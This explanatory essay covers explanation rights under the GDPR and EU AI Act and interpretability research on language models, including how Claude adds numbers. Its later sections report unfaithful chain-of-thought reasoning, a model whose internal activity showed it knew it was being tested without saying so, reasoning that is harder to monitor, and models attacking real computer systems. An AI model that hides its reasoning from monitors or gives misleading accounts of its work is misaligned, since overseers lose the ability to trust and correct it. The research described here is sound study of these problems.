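The GDPR's right to an explanation has a large gap because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. It would not have applied if an employee of the phone operator had seriously considered CK's application and used the score as one piece of evidence. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap. It regulates "high-risk" AI systems in particular, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it in their work.

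Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations. *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets an affected person ask the deployer about a decision that relied on such a system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

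| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who explains | The company responsible for processing the data | The provider | The deployer |
| To whom | The data subject | The deployer | The affected person |
| What | How the company used the person's data to reach a result | What the system can do and how to interpret its output | The system's role and the main elements of one decision |
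| If a person made the final decision | Usually no right to the logic | Applies | Applies |

The AI Act follows the common pairing of global explanations with experts and local explanations with lay people more closely than the GDPR does. Professionals receive general information about the system, and affected people receive an explanation of one decision. In the terminology of Ras and colleagues, however, a deployer that bought its system is still a lay user.

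Article 86 may give people less than CK won. An operator could answer, "Our employee refused your application because your credit score was below 50 and you had an unpaid bill." This answer states the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, but not why the score was low. The operator may not know why unless the provider has told it. An operator that only buys scores from an agency that runs the system may not count as a deployer. The article also applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR.

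### Changes in 2026

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed many duties concerning high-risk systems, including those in Article 13. The National Law Review reports that the new date for systems in Annex III, including those for credit assessment, is 2 December 2027.

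Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendment doesn't change the dates of duties it doesn't specifically address, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether anyone can use it yet, because it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the amended timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* also postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no system in Annex III legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. If courts reject this argument, deployers will have to explain decisions for more than a year before providers owe them the information in Article 13.

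The GDPR's provisions on explanation have not changed, but the European Commission proposed amendments in 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed on their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, which should happen in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

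The package could also affect people in CK's position, although much of the public argument has been about cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. The Commission wants to let companies refuse Article 15 requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, covered by the German news site netzpolitik.org, concludes that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers, for instance, have used requests for their data to defend their rights as workers. A company might claim that such a request has little to do with data protection, and it could raise the same objection against someone who wants to challenge a refused contract.

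## How a language model adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

A company that makes decisions with a large language model could ask the model for its reasons and give them to customers as explanations. Such a model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, so it can write reasons as easily as decisions. The reasons will probably be clear and concise, as EU law requires. But they also have to describe the procedure that the company actually applied, and nobody can tell from the text alone whether they do.

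*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Most people learned this method at school, but the researchers found a different one inside the network.

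### Tracing one answer

They used an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps that led to one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one.

1. Build a more readable imitation of the network. A single unit, or neuron, often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the work of Claude's neurons with 30 million new units, each of which tends to respond to one thing, such as a number ending in 6. They call these units features, but unlike income or debt, these are inside the model, so "internal features" is a clearer name.
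2. Correct the imitation for one prompt. The researchers measure its errors on that prompt and add them back as separate items, which they can't interpret. They also copy the original model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of a text to another.
3. Calculate how much each internal feature contributes to later ones and to the output.
4. Remove the minor contributions, label the remaining internal features by looking at texts in which they are active, and group similar ones by hand.
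5. Change some of the internal features in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph.

The calculation in step 3 is simple because, once the attention is fixed, contributions add up. The total input to an internal feature *t* is

*h*<sub>*t*</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *a*<sub>*s*</sub> · *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*s*</sub> is the activity of an earlier item *s* and *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is the strength of its connection to *t*. If *s* has an activity of 5 and a connection of 0.5, it contributes 2.5. If the total is 3, *s* accounts for most of it. The internal feature becomes active when its total passes a threshold.

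The imitation is a surrogate model, and its fidelity is modest before the corrections in step 2. In tests on a smaller language model, the best imitation chose the same next token as the original about half the time. After the corrections, the imitation gives exactly the same output as the original on the chosen prompt, but only because the researchers have put the missing parts back. Step 5 matters because matching outputs on that prompt don't show that the two models work in the same way.

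### An estimate and a last digit

For 36 + 59, the graph has separate parallel paths. One estimates the sum. Internal features for adding a number near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. That feature feeds into another for a sum near 92. A separate path computes the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a path of intermediate precision.

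An estimate and a last digit are together enough to determine the sum, though neither is enough alone. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so if the estimate is off by less than 5, the correct sum is the one closest to it. For an estimate of 92, that number is 95.

The "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The network needs such entries because an internal feature can only add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose one feature tried to recognise every pair of digits that adds up to 5. Let *h*(*a*, *b*) be how far its total is above the threshold for the digits *a* and *b*. Since each digit makes its own separate contribution,

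*h*(1, 4) + *h*(2, 3) = *h*(1, 3) + *h*(2, 4).

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. An intermediate step that recognises particular pairs avoids the problem.

To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of groups of internal features in Claude itself. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed and the model answered 98. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the resemblance to 9 + 9 with the tens digit unchanged, because reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The answer 98 doesn't rule out carrying either, since adding 39 and 59 by the schoolbook method also gives 98. The internal features for the rough size stayed mostly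 the same, which is better evidence against carrying. In the schoolbook method, the tens depend on the sum of the ones, so disturbing the ones should have changed those features too.

The model's account is therefore partly right. The model does combine 6 and 9 from memory, but the researchers found no sign that it carried a 1 or added the tens separately. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to add through whatever changes to the network make its answers more accurate.

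The model's reply shows why 36 + 59 is 95, and anyone can use it to check the sum. But the researchers had asked how the model got the answer, and the reply does not describe that correctly.

### Both explanations are local

The attribution graph explains one output for one prompt, so it is local. It is also for experts, because even after step 4 a graph often has hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained person can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting the experiments to confirm it. Making a graph also requires access to the network's internals, which Anthropic has but its customers don't.

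The model's own account is also local, and anyone who can add can understand it. A reader could easily take it as a description of how the model adds in general, because the schoolbook method works for any two numbers and nothing in the text would make them suspicious. Lay people tend to overrate how well they understand a model even when its explanations are accurate, and this one describes a method they already know.

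An expert can still summarize a graph in a few plain sentences about an estimate and a last digit, and a lay reader can follow them as easily as the story about carrying. But the reader can't check either version and has to trust whoever wrote it.

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this explanation, called a chain of thought, can also be wrong about how they reached the answer. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the model started from a target answer and worked backwards to an intermediate value that would lead to it. A reader would see the intermediate value first and assume that the answer followed from it.

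### What would a global explanation be?

Researchers can follow an internal feature across many texts. The "6 + 9" feature was also active in texts without a written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model predict that a measurement starting at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. The model can get this year by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

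Like the asthma curve in the pneumonia model, this finding is global but describes only a small part of the model. Internal features don't always recur so neatly. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with "during" and found no internal feature that was active in all of them, because in the imitation the job was split among several more specialised features. In larger imitations, which capture more of the model, such jobs are split even further.

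Researchers can also list the connections between internal features. Some connections have the same strength for every prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues call these strengths global weights. For example, an internal feature that makes the model output a number ending in 5 receives input from the features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Such a list comes closer to a complete global explanation, but most of the connections are hard to interpret. With millions of internal features in one network, even unrelated ones are connected, and a strong connection has no effect if its two features are never active together.

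The researchers therefore adjusted each weight *V* by how active the source *s* tends to be when the target *t* is active:

adjusted weight = *V*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> × E[*a*<sub>*s*</sub>*a*<sub>*t*</sub>] / E[*a*<sub>*t*</sub>],

where E is the average over many texts. Suppose the target is active in 100 texts, always with a strength of 1, and a source with a weight of 2 is active in half of them, also with a strength of 1. The adjusted weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A source with a weight of 10 that is never active at the same time as the target gets 0.

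The adjustment removes much of the clutter but can also hide important connections. In Claude, internal features for well-known names suppress features that would make the model reply that it can't answer. Because this suppression works, the two kinds of feature are rarely active together, so the formula treats the connection between them as unimportant. The global weights also leave out every influence that passes through attention.

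The approach worked much better when the researchers considered only two-digit addition. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept the internal features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. But in the smaller language model, 2,931 features were prominent on these sums, so even a global explanation of this one skill is far too long for a person to read.

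An accountant deciding whether to rely on the model could use a much simpler explanation, such as a list of the sums it gets wrong. The list would also be global, at least for sums of this size, and could be made without looking inside the network, but it wouldn't show how the model adds.

### Where attribution graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify. The published examples are successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of what the model does. A lender that must explain every refusal to the applicant couldn't rely on this method.

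Attention is one of the main reasons for the failures. The graph shows the information that attention moves but not why the model moved it. In one test, the prompt asked when the Second World War ended and gave three options, of which (B) was 1945. The graph for the answer "B" showed little more than the letter's path from the right option to the output. It didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

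The imitation's errors can also make up most of the graph. When a prompt used oddly spelled and capitalised words to ask for malicious software, almost everything the graph showed for those words was errors that nobody could interpret, so the researchers could not trace why the model had refused.

The labels that researchers give to features can also be wrong. For addition, researchers can check a label against all 10,000 sums. Doing so showed that they had made many mistakes when they relied on ordinary texts. For instance, they had mistaken a "6 + 9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5. Few other subjects allow such a complete check.

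### How surveys sort explanations of language models

Research that takes networks apart in this way is called mechanistic interpretability, and papers classify it differently. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into local explainability and mechanistic interpretability. It reports that an earlier survey by Singh and colleagues treated "global" and "mechanistic" explanations as one category. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) lists local, global and mechanistic as three levels.

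The addition example doesn't fit any of these schemes, because its graph is both mechanistic and local. "Mechanistic" refers to what the explanation describes, and "local" to how many inputs it covers. Putting them on one list repeats the mistake Speith found in older taxonomies.

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, also class mechanistic interpretability as global, but they treat scope and the part of the system explained as separate properties. They focus mainly on who needs which explanation. They expect customers and doctors to need local explanations, and scientists and business decision-makers to prefer global ones. Developers may want either, depending on whether they are investigating an odd case or improving part of the model. This approach is more flexible than pairing experts with global explanations and lay people with local ones, since a business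 manager may want a global explanation but know nothing about how the model works.

To see which methods the field uses, two researchers collected 14,676 papers on explaining systems that process language. A language model selected 2,009 of them as relevant and labelled their methods by several properties. One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 papers by hand and agreed with more than 90% of the labels for each property.

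| Research field | Local explanations | Global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Healthcare, including psychology | 66.5% | 33.5% |
| Neuroscience | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Social sciences, economics and education | 57.7% | 42.3% |

Calderon and Reichart conclude that healthcare favours local explanations because patients and therapists care about individual decisions, while neuroscientists and social scientists prefer global ones. The figures for healthcare and neuroscience fit this, but most of the social science papers used local explanations, in almost the same proportion as in language processing.

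The counts also differ between developers and everyone else. Explanations of how internal components affect one another were about five times as common in language processing as in other fields. Among the papers from 2023 and 2024 that used large language models, mechanistic interpretability made up 15.2% in language processing and 2.6% elsewhere. Explanations that a model writes about its own output made up 30.8% in language processing and 48.7% elsewhere. Outside language processing, such explanations made up only 6.2% in papers that didn't use large language models.

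These figures describe researchers, so a medical paper isn't evidence of what patients want. Calderon and Reichart suspect that convenience explains part of the pattern, since anyone can ask a model for its reasons, while tracing its internal features takes special skills. They find the rapid adoption of self-explanations concerning because nobody has settled whether they are reliable.

### Faithful or useful?

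*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge self-explanations by more than their reliability. It distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. It adds actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. The paper considers self-explanations highly plausible and their faithfulness questionable, but says they could be highly actionable.

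They doubt that the explanations are faithful, partly because a model writes its explanation in the same way as any other text, with no special access to its own workings. Asking the model for reasons may even change its decision. They also doubt the usual tests of faithfulness, which remove the words an explanation mentions and check whether the output changes. A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, or react to a missing comma. It may also keep predicting whether a review is positive after researchers delete every word that expresses an opinion.

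The addition example gives a simpler reason to doubt such tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that the tests rest on several assumptions, including that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. A child who carries the 1 and a network that combines an estimate with a last digit both get 95, and if we change 36 to 37, both get 96. Changing the input can't show which method the network used, so the researchers had to look inside it.

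Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest using self-explanations as arguments for people to examine. A medical model could list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who can judge the evidence without knowing how the model produced it. They also suggest having language models translate faithful but complicated explanations into plain language, with safeguards against invented claims. XstrAI does roughly this with SHAP values.

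They call actionability "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it" and write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That claim is too strong for the sum, because the story about carrying is unfaithful but still a safe way to check the answer. The story would be a poor guide to the model's mistakes, because someone who believed it would expect errors mainly in sums that involve carrying and might not check 31 + 64, although a bad estimate could make that answer wrong just as easily.

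The difference matters more for a refused loan, because an applicant challenging the decision needs a faithful explanation, which a doctor weighing evidence can do without. Suppose a language model refuses an applicant because of their address but writes that their income is too low. The applicant could find a better-paid job and be refused again. The explanation may be useful as financial advice, but it isn't the one that the Court of Justice said people are entitled to.

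### Translating internal activity into text

Attribution graphs track the model's computation more closely than its self-explanations do, but they are much harder to read. Anthropic's researchers have since tried to produce plain-language explanations from the network's internal activity. Their paper *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces the method by noting that the older tools "don't speak for themselves".

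*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the language model being explained. One learns to turn a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description. The other receives only the description and learns to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so the description has to contain information about the internal activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped its researchers find cases where the model's internal activity reflected that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

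Such a description is local, since it covers the activity at one point in one text, and people can read it without learning to interpret a graph. But the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or even understandable. The two copies could in principle come to use a word differently from people, and a human reader would then misunderstand the description even though the reconstruction succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

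On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. The team now prioritizes research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A team at Google DeepMind had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

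One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become a worse guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly. Another reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate unwanted behaviour by its models, including attacks on real computer systems, and publicly explain its causes.
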